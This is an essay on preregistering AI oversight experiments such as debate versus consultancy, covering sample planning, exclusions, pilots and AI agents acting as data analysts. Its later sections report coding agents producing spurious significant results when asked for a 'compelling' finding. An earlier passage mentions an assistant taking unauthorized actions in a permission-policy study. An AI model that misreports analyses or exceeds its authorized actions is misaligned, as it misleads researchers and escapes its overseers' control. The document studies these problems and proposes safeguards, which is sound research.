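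The plan should also say what happens if something changes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies of a language model and used a very strict rule. The plan for the fourth study named the hardware and driver, allowed one change to them before the first replication run, and required the team to stop if either changed later. Any recorded deviation from the plan made every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper draws no verdict from that study. This rule is hard to abuse, but it treats trivial and serious changes alike. In a study with 200 paid judges, it makes more sense to report each deviation and repeat the analysis without the affected sessions.

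### What a pilot may decide

A pilot can show whether the instructions make sense, how long a session takes, how many people quit and how often the model refuses to argue. It can also give a rough estimate of the correlation within judges. The pilot's judges and stories must stay out of the main study, because the team has already made decisions based on them.

A team should not base its expected effect on a pilot. With 30 judgments per method, a true ten-point advantage could easily appear as anything from a 14-point loss to a 34-point gain. A team that saw a 25-point gain and planned for it would recruit far too few judges, and one that saw a loss might abandon a method that works.

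If the team wants to adjust the difficulty of the task, it can register the pilot as a first stage, with rules for what follows. Vaccaro gives the example of adding context if accuracy is below 20% and using harder items if it is above 90%. A debate team could apply such a rule to the combined accuracy of all pilot judges, with thresholds suited to two-answer questions, so it would never need to see which method was ahead.

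### Margins for "no worse" and "no difference"

A nonsignificant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. To claim equivalence, researchers need a margin, the largest difference they will ignore. Two methods are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero. A method is non-inferior if the interval excludes a loss larger than the margin, however much better the method might be. Non-inferiority is the right test for a cheaper method, such as a debate with one round instead of three.

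Yan's experiment shows why the plan should include a non-inferiority margin. Besides the seven unauthorized actions, the assistant took 11 that the task required, and people in every group completed nearly all of the required ones. This result is consistent with the idea that writing rules in advance did not make the assistant less useful, but Yan had not preregistered a margin and so did not claim that the groups were equivalent.

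In the initial sample, the rules group completed 0.7 percentage points more of the required actions than the group with the AI reviewer, with an interval from 1.9 points fewer to 3.4 more. The rules would have counted as non-inferior with a margin of five points but not with a margin of one. Someone who had already seen the interval could have set the margin at two points to get a non-inferior result.

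The debate plan uses its ten-point margin to define a result that counts against the hypothesis. The confidence interval should extend about 6.4 points either side of the estimated lead for debate. An estimated lead of more than 6.4 points would support the hypothesis, and a lead of less than 3.6 points, or a deficit, would count against it. Anything between would be inconclusive. If debate makes no difference, the study has about an 86% chance of a result that counts against the hypothesis.

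This result would rule out a ten-point benefit but not a five-point one. A company that would adopt debate for a five-point gain needs a smaller margin and a much larger study, with about 280 judges per method before allowing for variation between questions.

### Which template to use

No standard form covers everything in this plan. AsPredicted's form has eight questions and is quick to fill in. The Open Science Framework's standard form is longer, with separate fields for random assignment, blinding, the stopping rule and missing data, but neither form has a field for the AI.

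van Miltenburg and colleagues drafted forms for research on language technology, which they describe as a starting point for discussion. One covers engineering experiments and another covers human evaluation. They also point out that "data" can mean a test set, a model's output or people's judgments, so a study can still be worth preregistering when some of these exist. In a debate experiment, the judgments matter most, but transcripts that already exist should be disclosed as well.

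| Template | What it covers well | What a debate experiment has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AsPredicted | Hypothesis, outcome, exclusions, sample size | Model, prompts, transcripts, fallback order, margin |
| Open Science Framework standard form | The same, plus random assignment, stopping rule and missing data | Model, prompts, transcripts, how often the adviser is right |
| van Miltenburg and colleagues, engineering form | Software, hardware, settings, familiarity with the data set | Prompts, refusals, assignment of judges |
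| van Miltenburg and colleagues, human evaluation questions | Judges' training and background, what they see, statistical power | Comparator, main test, stopping rule |
| Vaccaro | Model version, prompts, retries, refusals, pilot history | Recruitment, pay and dropout of human judges |
| Thomas and colleagues | Rules for choosing, rejecting and replacing a model | The same, plus repeated judgments by one person |

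The most practical choice is the Open Science Framework's standard form, with an attached file that follows Vaccaro's template for the AI components. The framework lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years. The team needs this because judges could cheat if the attached questions became public before the study ended.

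## How often oversight studies have preregistered

Researchers report preregistering two of the six oversight experiments in the table below, all published in 2025 or 2026. Three of the six are the studies by Recchia, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues. The other three came from topic searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to eight data sets, with tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI debates in which one side might be using a rhetorical trick.

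| Study | What the judges did | Judges | Advance planning reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Questioned an AI adviser, or researched its answers online | 192 and 106 | Public preregistration of both experiments, with deviations |
| Liu and colleagues | Read a debate about a detective story | 400, of whom 369 counted | Preregistration on the Open Science Framework, with deviations |
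| Carro and colleagues | Read a debate or questioned a consultant about a scientific development | 507 | Power analysis only |
| Rahman and colleagues | Questioned debaters or a consultant about COVID-19 claims | 68 | No preregistration reported |
| Jain and colleagues | Checked facts, at first without AI help | 475 in the first round | No preregistration reported |
| Shi and colleagues | Answered safety-related questions with and without AI help | 416 | No preregistration reported |

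"No preregistration reported" means that the researchers mention none where they introduce the study and describe its design, though a plan may still exist. Yan preregistered the permission-policy experiment but doesn't mention this in the abstract or introduction, and Recchia and colleagues leave the registration of their first experiment out of the conference version of their paper. The true count may therefore be higher than two of six.

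The count starts in 2025, so it leaves out the earlier experiments by Parrish, Bowman, Michael, Khan and their colleagues. At least two of those teams made important decisions after they began collecting data. Bowman and colleagues dropped participants after seeing their scores, and Michael and colleagues added their consultancy baseline after four months.

Six studies are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample, two of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. The count also depends on how an oversight experiment is defined. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, preregistered four experiments in which a language model argued for an assigned answer. This setup is close to consultancy, although they present the work as research on trust and persuasion. Including their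 paper and Yan's would make the count four of eight.

Neither of the two preregistered studies in the table tested whether debate helps people more than consultancy does. Recchia and colleagues compared ways of presenting one model's advice, and Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks. Rahman's and Carro's teams did compare debate with consultancy, but they report no preregistration. Readers therefore have no public plan against which to check the recent evidence from human judges for debate's advantage.

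The searches found no registered report of a debate, consultancy or sandwiching study, but they could have missed one because they were by topic, not by publication format.

### Inside the two newest plans

Liu and colleagues used language models to write both sides of 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 debates, one side relied on a trick such as padding its argument or adding legal jargon. The main prediction in their plan was that judges would lean towards the side with the trick, and they did, by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002). The result is limited to four stories and to tricks that had already swayed at least one of six LLM judges, because the team had discarded the other tricks.

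The team lists five deviations, the most important of which concerns exclusions. The plan said that judges who failed a comprehension or attention check would be dropped, but it did not describe either check. In the study, judges had to pass the comprehension check to enter. Afterwards the team excluded 31 people who had failed questions about the story or had read faster than 400 words a minute. Adding a reading-speed limit after the plan was written could create a false difference between two methods. But the main test here compares judges who saw a trick on one side with judges who saw it on the other, so the limit probably removed similar people from both groups.

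Two of the other changes hardly matter. The team cut the bonus for a right answer from $1 to $0.50 and reported its results in percentage points instead of odds ratios. It also paused recruitment three times to check the data, although the plan had allowed for one pause. The extra pauses are harmless as long as nobody tests the hypothesis during a pause.

The last deviation, a dropped hypothesis, is the hardest to spot in an ordinary paper, and readers would not know about it without the plan and the list of deviations. The plan had predicted that people and LLM judges would reach different verdicts. Liu and colleagues had the data to test this but left the comparison out because they considered it less central than their other questions.

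Preregistration doesn't protect results that the plan doesn't cover. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a much larger gap than the one in the main result. The plan contained no hypothesis about speaking order. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because two of the mysteries were harder.

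Jones and colleagues registered the hypotheses and design of each of their four experiments. In the first, 123 people discussed science and logic questions with an adviser that had been right always, half the time or never. The plan named two outcomes for every prediction, and they sometimes disagreed. An adviser with a perfect record moved people's confidence further than one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). The difference in how often they won people over was not significant (p = 0.086), and a team without a plan could have left that result out.

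### Rates in other fields

Psychologists have measured preregistration most thoroughly. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* uses two random samples of 200 articles published in 2022, one from all psychology journals and one from prominent journals. *Preregistration Prevalence* (Simonsohn, 2023) covers every 2022 paper in four leading journals that publish psychology experiments.

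| Field | Sample | Share with a preregistration |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, all journals | 188 articles from 2014–2017 | 3% |
| Psychology, all journals | 200 articles from 2022 | 7% |
| Psychology, prominent journals | 200 articles from 2022 | 14% |
| Four leading journals with psychology experiments | All papers from 2022 | 43% |
| Oversight experiments | Six studies from 2025–2026 | Two of six |

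The gap between 14% and 43% arises partly because Simonsohn counted a paper as preregistered if any one of its studies was, and psychology papers often contain several studies. He also chose journals known for experiments, while the larger survey covered all kinds of empirical article. He considers 43% a lower bound because his sample included reviews and other papers with nothing to preregister.

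His figure is the fairest comparison for oversight research, because every study in the table collected new judgments. By that standard, two of six studies preregistering is unremarkable. Comparing oversight research with psychology as a whole makes its rate look misleadingly high, because many psychology articles do not involve experiments.

Simonsohn also found that preregistrations can be hard to reach. About half of the papers that linked to an AsPredicted plan used the anonymous version meant for peer reviewers, and in a handful of papers he could not find the plan. Recchia and colleagues give the address of their plan in the text. Liu and colleagues state that they preregistered, but they cite a journal article about the Open Science Framework instead of the plan.

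Research on AI persuasion asks a closely related question, whether a model can talk people into changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people held typed conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. With the four by Jones and colleagues, that makes eight preregistered experiments in two papers, which isn't enough to establish a rate for the field. But most oversight experiments, like these, randomly assign people to different kinds of exchange with a language model, so their method doesn't prevent preregistration.

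### Why teams may not register

Conference deadlines may be one reason researchers don't preregister. Computing researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, while preregistration developed around journals. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with 18 early-career researchers in human-computer interaction. One had never preregistered because the field's main outlets were conferences such as CHI and CSCW.

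Conference deadlines explain the lack of registered reports better than they explain the lack of preregistration. A registered report goes through several rounds of review before data collection, which is hard to fit into a yearly conference cycle. An ordinary preregistration needs nobody's approval, and Recchia and colleagues filed two preregistrations and still presented their work at a conference.

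Some interviewees misunderstood what preregistration involves. One doctoral student thought, but was not sure, that someone had to approve the method before data collection could start, which is true only of registered reports. Another believed that researchers could not change their method after registering. Either belief makes preregistration seem more burdensome than it is. The interviews can't show how common these beliefs are among people who run oversight experiments.

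Computing venues have also put little pressure on researchers to preregister. When *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts* appeared in 2020, no venue in human-computer interaction had officially adopted rules such as the Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, a set of standards for journals. CHI's guide for authors and reviewers has included a section on transparency since the 2020 conference, according to Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2023) in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency*. In research on language technology, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) still treats compulsory preregistration as a proposal open to debate. Simonsohn wants journals to go further and reject experiments that were not preregistered unless the authors give a good reason.

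Studies involving a government institute aren't always preregistered either. Shi and colleagues report no preregistration, although one of the study's senior researchers works at the UK AI Security Institute. Ethics boards see many studies before they begin, so they could check for preregistration, but they mainly consider consent and harm. Brown University's board decided that the detective-story experiment did not formally count as human subjects research, so the experiment had no formal review.

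Engineering habits may matter more than any rule. Engineers often guard against chance results by tuning a system on one set of examples and testing it on another. Jain and colleagues did not do this when they combined human and AI verdicts. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority otherwise. They chose 62% because it gave one of the highest accuracies, then reported the result on the same 1,918 examples. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% (p = 0.012). Other cut-offs also improved accuracy, so the gain did not depend on choosing 62%, but the p-value does not account for the search for a cut-off.

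Shi and colleagues, whose corresponding author is also Rishub Jain, fitted their cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on another. Across 260 configurations, the best rule in each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or AI verdicts alone, whichever were more accurate. The tasks were different, so the separate test set may not explain the whole change. A separate test set keeps a team from tuning its cut-offs to the test results, but the team can still choose a different accuracy measure or drop certain judges afterwards.

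Some engineers write plans without filing them in a registry. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of LLM judges, recorded its hypotheses, tests and selection rules before any judgments were collected. It stored them under a version-control tag, a label that marks one state of a set of files, and calls this self-registration. Sending the same files to a public registry would take little extra work.

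Low cost may also make planning seem less urgent in this kind of work. That team collected about 130,000 LLM judgments in 24 hours for $237, so it could collect new data the next day if an analysis turned out badly. Recchia and colleagues paid the 106 judges in their second experiment about $90,000 before bonuses. A researcher used to cheap experiments may not think to plan the analysis before starting an expensive one.

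### Pilots that never become a paper

Teams also develop their methods by trying things out, and a pilot that works can grow into the main study. Jones and colleagues kept the two separate, using pilot data to choose their sample size and registering each experiment before running it. In the first two experiments, the final conversation was about the question the participant had been least confident about, while in the last two it was about one they had answered confidently. Readers can see this change because each design had its own registration.

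Failed pilots usually leave no record. Researchers at New York University's Alignment Research Group wanted to test debate across a much wider gap in expertise than stories can provide. They showed non-programmers a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was right. The judges read either a debate between two language models or a single consultant's arguments, and could use a search engine.

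The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The five judges had all worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The first pilot used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and gave the models a step-by-step record of the program running. The side defending the wrong answer got a version of this record that another copy of the model had falsified. Claude refused to help when the prompts hinted at lying, so the team removed those instructions.

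Neither pilot worked. The models argued too poorly for wrong answers on the easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on the hard ones. The team dropped the project and described it in a post on an online forum, so someone searching only journals and conference proceedings would not find it.

The researchers considered the set-up invalid and did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate. Judges did so well with a single consultant that the experiment could not represent an AI capable of deceiving people. This is a sensible reason to stop. But if many teams continue only when consultants fool the judges, consultancy will do badly in most published studies, and debate will look better by comparison.

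Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time with either method, and that a team goes ahead only if at least three of ten pilot consultancies end in a wrong answer. The pilots that pass will have an average consultancy accuracy of about 61%. If the team includes the pilot sessions in its paper, debate starts with a nine-point lead that comes entirely from the decision to continue.

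Leaving the pilot out of the main data removes that false lead, but the published studies would still cover only the tasks on which consultants had seemed deceptive enough. Readers would need to know how many other tasks the team had tried. The forum post gives this information for one project. A preregistration filed after a successful pilot gives it only if the researchers describe their earlier attempts.

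## Arguments for and against preregistering oversight research

Several teams have run oversight experiments without reporting a plan, and some arguments against preregistration would justify doing so. The strength of those arguments depends on features of this research, such as what the experiments cost and who will act on the results.

### Four premises

The case for preregistering oversight experiments has four premises:

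1. Companies and governments will use the results to decide how far to trust strong AI systems.
2. The experiments are small and open to many analyses.
3. The people who run or fund them often hope that a method works.
4. Fixing the analysis in advance limits what that hope can do.

Some of the companies that train models on human judgments also run oversight experiments, and they could adopt or drop a method because of one. It is not yet certain that the results will guide decisions, since the safety case for debate by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues is only a sketch, and a careful company would want other evidence besides experiments on questions with known answers. But a fair chance that they will is enough for the argument for preregistration, because a mistaken decision would be hard to notice later.

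The evidence that the experiments are small and can be analyzed in many ways is much stronger. An experiment with a few hundred trials can easily allow 36 defensible analyses, and one doubtful judgment could have moved the main result of Michael and colleagues across the 5% significance threshold. Only very large effects hold up under almost any analysis.

There is little direct evidence about what oversight researchers hope to find. Parrish and colleagues announced null results in the titles of both their papers, so researchers' hopes don't always determine what they report. Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether researchers' beliefs affect their results. In one project, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, cite the project as evidence that researchers'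 prior beliefs have no strong association with their results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, cite a later reanalysis that did find an association. The case for preregistration can hold even if researchers' hopes don't bias their results, since wanting a publishable result creates similar pressure.

A preregistered plan limits the influence of researchers' hopes only if it fixes how they will interpret the results as well as how they will test the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs its own analyses, 20 times on the immigration data. With a neutral prompt, it concluded in 10% of runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for drawing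 a conclusion from its estimates. Similarly, among the 73 human teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The sample debate plan therefore also specifies how the team will interpret each possible result.

### The exchange among language researchers

van Miltenburg and colleagues made the case for preregistering research on language technology in 2021. They thought it added little work, because ethics boards already ask for a similar description. They also thought that registered reports would let researchers work slowly without fear that someone else would publish first.

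Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny favours preregistration and Socart doubts it. They discuss the peer-reviewed kind, and several of Socart's doubts also apply to oversight research:

- Researchers can explore quietly and then register only the hypothesis that already looks true. Zeny answers that they should register before collecting data, and Socart objects that few language papers collect any. Oversight experiments with human judges nearly always do, so Zeny's answer works for them.
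- A negative result is harder to establish than a positive one. One successful setting shows that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would take every setting. A debate experiment can avoid this by making a narrower claim, for example that one debate protocol is less than ten points better than one form of consultancy.
- People who have publicly predicted a result may become attached to it and try harder to obtain it. This is plausible, and a team can reduce the risk by registering a question instead of a prediction.
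- A team could register an idea, discourage others from pursuing it and then never run the study. Private registration prevents this, though two teams may then do the same work without knowing it. For a field with so few replications, that would be no great loss.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux propose a compromise in which reviewers could reject a paper for lack of preregistration if it tests a hypothesis and concerns an application where society can tolerate little error, such as medical decision support. Researchers could still publish exploratory work if they labelled it as such. Other language research could do without preregistration because experiments are quick, replication is easy and mistakes do little harm.

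Those reasons hold for a study with LLM judges that costs a few hundred dollars, but not for the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which took several weeks and about $90,000 in pay. If companies rely on such experiments when they decide how to supervise models, mistakes will also have serious consequences. The compromise of 2023 would therefore cover most confirmatory experiments with human judges, even though the researchers who proposed it gave more weight to the drawbacks of preregistration than to its benefits.

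### Objections and replies

Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration may make research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve reasoning or theory, and van Miltenburg and colleagues list this among its limitations. A flawless preregistered study might find that debate beats consultancy by eight points on questions about short stories. Without a theory of why, researchers still wouldn't know whether the lead would grow or disappear with a stronger model or a different kind of question.

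Limited theory is a good reason to develop more of it, but not a reason to avoid preregistration. Debate also has more theory behind it than many oversight methods. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, debate should help most when a false argument contains an error that the judge can check. A team that registers this prediction and sees it fail has learned something about the theory. It would learn less by looking for an explanation afterwards, because it could find one for almost any result.

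Another objection, made by Pham and Oh in 2021, is that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good science. They are right. A team that publishes its data and finds the same large effect in every reasonable analysis has good evidence without a plan, and a team with a perfect plan can still run a bad experiment. But a large sample is also neither necessary nor sufficient, and it is still worth recruiting. A plan is useful if it makes a study more reliable. The best evidence that it can comes from registered reports, whose hypotheses fail far more often than those in ordinary articles. The evidence for plans that nobody reviews is weaker. Pham and Oh's point is most useful as a warning against treating the word "preregistered" as a mark of quality.

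Critics also say that plans are vague and that researchers ignore them. Even a careful description leaves a lot open. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 estimates from a published paper on immigration and welfare. Given only the methods, the agents got the direction and significance right for 69% and 78% of the estimates, but they almost never got the exact numbers. With the original code, they matched the published numbers. The written description had omitted details such as how to treat the data value for people who hadn't stated their income. A team running a debate experiment can close most of these gaps by testing its analysis script on simulated data and attaching it to the plan.

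Researchers depart from their plans, but registering those plans lets others measure the departures. Alizadeh and colleagues examined 20 of the 73 human teams and found that the teams ran about 1.8 times as many statistical models as their registered designs implied, without documenting the extra ones.

The pace of AI development is a more serious problem for oversight research. Reviewers may take months to approve a registered report, and the model to be tested may be obsolete by then. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a study which found that most results about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication.

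This counts against slow review, but an ordinary preregistration takes perhaps a day. Waiting for a new model need not take long either. Thomas and colleagues, who recommend registering a study before the model it will use exists, calculated that a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible release. Some findings also last longer than the models. Ehud Reiter, who studies language generation, discusses an experiment on medical advice in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (2026). He finds the models' scores less interesting than the fact that every model did much better when given the medical scenario directly than when members of the public described it. A debate study's findings are more likely to last if its hypothesis is about how people judge arguments rather than about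 one model's score.

The last objection is that much oversight work is engineering, which depends on searching. A team may try 50 debate formats to find one that works, and a preregistered plan would only slow it down. The statisticians Gelman and Loken, whom van Miltenburg and colleagues quote, wrote of their own applied research, "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." Socart makes the same point about researchers who explored a multilingual language model and found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have known beforehand which comparison would matter.

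It is reasonable not to require a plan for a search through 50 debate formats. A test of whether the winning format works should still be preregistered, because the best of 50 will look better than it is in the data used to choose it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest preregistering a replication on new data, or only the human evaluation. A team studying debate could try all 50 formats on LLM judges, choose one, and preregister a single experiment with people.

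### Four alternatives on one data set

Other safeguards may do some of the same work. Suppose a team has shown debates to 200 judges and consultancies to another 200, with one question each. In each group, 20 judges finished in under four minutes and another 20 failed an attention check. The team can keep or drop either kind:

| Judges included | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Debate's lead | p |
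|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 134 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 5 points | 0.30 |
| All but the fast judges | 124 of 180 | 110 of 180 | 8 points | 0.12 |
| All but those who failed the check | 128 of 180 | 112 of 180 | 9 points | 0.07 |
| Neither kind | 118 of 160 | 98 of 160 | 12.5 points | 0.02 |

Preregistration stops the team from choosing which exclusion rule to use after seeing the results under each one. But if the plan happened to name a rule that produced a significant result, the paper could report that result, and readers might never learn how much it depended on the exclusions.

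A multiverse analysis catches this by reporting all four rows. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which rows to include. Thomas and colleagues consider such robustness checks an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on analyses by AI agents, highlights a finding by Bertran and colleagues, who classified agents' choices with a fixed list. About a third of 1,120 items didn't fit the list, and in one example a choice missing from it changed the conclusion.

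With a held-out set, the team sets aside a random half of the judges, explores the other half freely, and tests its chosen analysis once on the held-out half. Suppose that in the first half, dropping both kinds of judge gives debate 62 right answers out of 80 and consultancy 47, a lead of 19 percentage points (p = 0.01). In the held-out half, the same rule gives 56 and 51, a lead of six points (p = 0.40), because the team had fitted its rule to chance. This method lets researchers respond to problems that nobody foresaw, which they can't do with a plan written before the data are collected. However, it reduces statistical power. If debate truly gave 70% accuracy and consultancy 60%, a test on the full sample would detect the difference 56% of the time, and a test on the held-out half only 32%.

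An independent replication uses new judges, new stories and new transcripts. Suppose a second team tests 400 judges with each method and finds 63% accuracy for debate and 62% for consultancy. That could mean the first team's consultancy prompt was unusually weak, or that its stories happened to suit debate. Such a fault would have remained under a preregistered plan, in all four rows of the table and in the locked half. Replication is also the most expensive safeguard. Rerunning the original code on the original data costs far less and catches errors in the calculation, though not in the experiment. AI agents are becoming reliable at this, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which tested them on 221 tasks from 54 papers.

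In a blinded analysis, someone outside the team shuffles the column that records which method each judge used. The analysts choose the exclusions and the statistical model using the rest of the data, write down their choices, and only then get the true column back. If 11 judges turn out to have taken part twice, the analysts can decide what to do without knowing which method the decision favours. Renaming the methods "A" and "B" wouldn't be enough, because debates and consultancies may take different amounts of time to read, which could reveal which is which. However, shuffling can hide a fault in one group, such as a consultancy page that failed to load for some judges, so the outsider has to look for such faults.

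All four safeguards still depend on a commitment that other people can check. Readers need to know who listed the versions in the multiverse, that the team opened the locked half only once, that the second team would have published any result, and that the analysts wrote down their choices before they saw the true column. A dated registration can provide a checkable commitment for each safeguard.

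### AI agents as analysts

The table above takes an afternoon to produce by hand, but an AI agent can produce it and hundreds of other versions in minutes. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

AI agents given the same data often reach different conclusions. Bertran and colleagues ran agents nearly 5,000 times on three data sets, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate fixed. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged a search for support. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. A second AI system audited each run and rejected more than half of those with prompts that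 sought confirmation, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can vary even between runs with identical settings. A preregistered plan that specifies only that an AI agent will analyse the data therefore fixes very little of the analysis.

Reviewers can't easily detect the search from the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including the one on immigration and welfare, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models, and the reported results tended to match the assigned beliefs. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics checked each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three approved 31 of them. A run took about 15 minutes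 and cost $1.68.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found much the same effect. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, it disappeared. But newer agents still searched for significance when the request invited it. The team simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". These are the shares of trials in which they reported a significant result:

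| Agent | Significant results with no real effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Testing each of the 18 outcomes in the data once would produce at least one false positive in at most about 60% of trials, so GPT-6-Luna must have varied more than the outcome. The behaviour also depends on the task, so a debate team can't know in advance which behaviour it will get. On data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its strongest finding, saying that it had looked at about 30 results and the best would seem more convincing than it was.

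Because an agent is a program, researchers can rerun it to measure its bias. Gunsilius and colleagues run the agent on random subsets of the data and compare how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable with how often it chooses it overall. In one analysis of the immigration data, the agent's rate was 2.4 times as high when the analysis looked favourable as it was overall. The correction multiplies the p-value by this ratio, raising it from 0.012 to 0.030. In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to about 5%.

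The correction is also a good argument for planning, because it greatly reduces power. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test only 50%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The planned test had the advantage of using the right outcome, which is easier to choose in a debate experiment, where accuracy is the obvious choice. The correction also assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results, and a team would need a dated record to show that.

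Agents also make full reporting cheaper. For about $100, Miao and colleagues had agents with different beliefs generate more than 6,000 analyses of the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed review. For each published human result, they calculated an m-value, which measures how unusual the result is among the defensible analyses. One result with an extremely strong effect had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 3% of the agents' analyses were as extreme. A team running a debate experiment could publish the same kind of distribution beside the result of its planned analysis for a tiny fraction of what it pays its judges.

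An m-value can miss a bias that the agents share. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for their immigration analysis, although the replays had shown that the agent favoured the analysis when it looked significant. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also all overlook the same option.

Using language models to label data creates a further problem. A debate team might ask a model to sort judges' written reasons into "followed the evidence" and "liked the style". Trying several prompts could produce a difference between methods before any statistical analysis began. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) treats this as a separate risk that adds to ordinary p-hacking. The remedy is to specify the labelling prompt and model in the plan, as the team would for the debaters.

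Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, and reporting many versions of any analysis an AI system produces. A team studying debate could combine this with preregistration by registering one script for the main test and a set number of agent runs for the multiverse analysis, then publishing every run.
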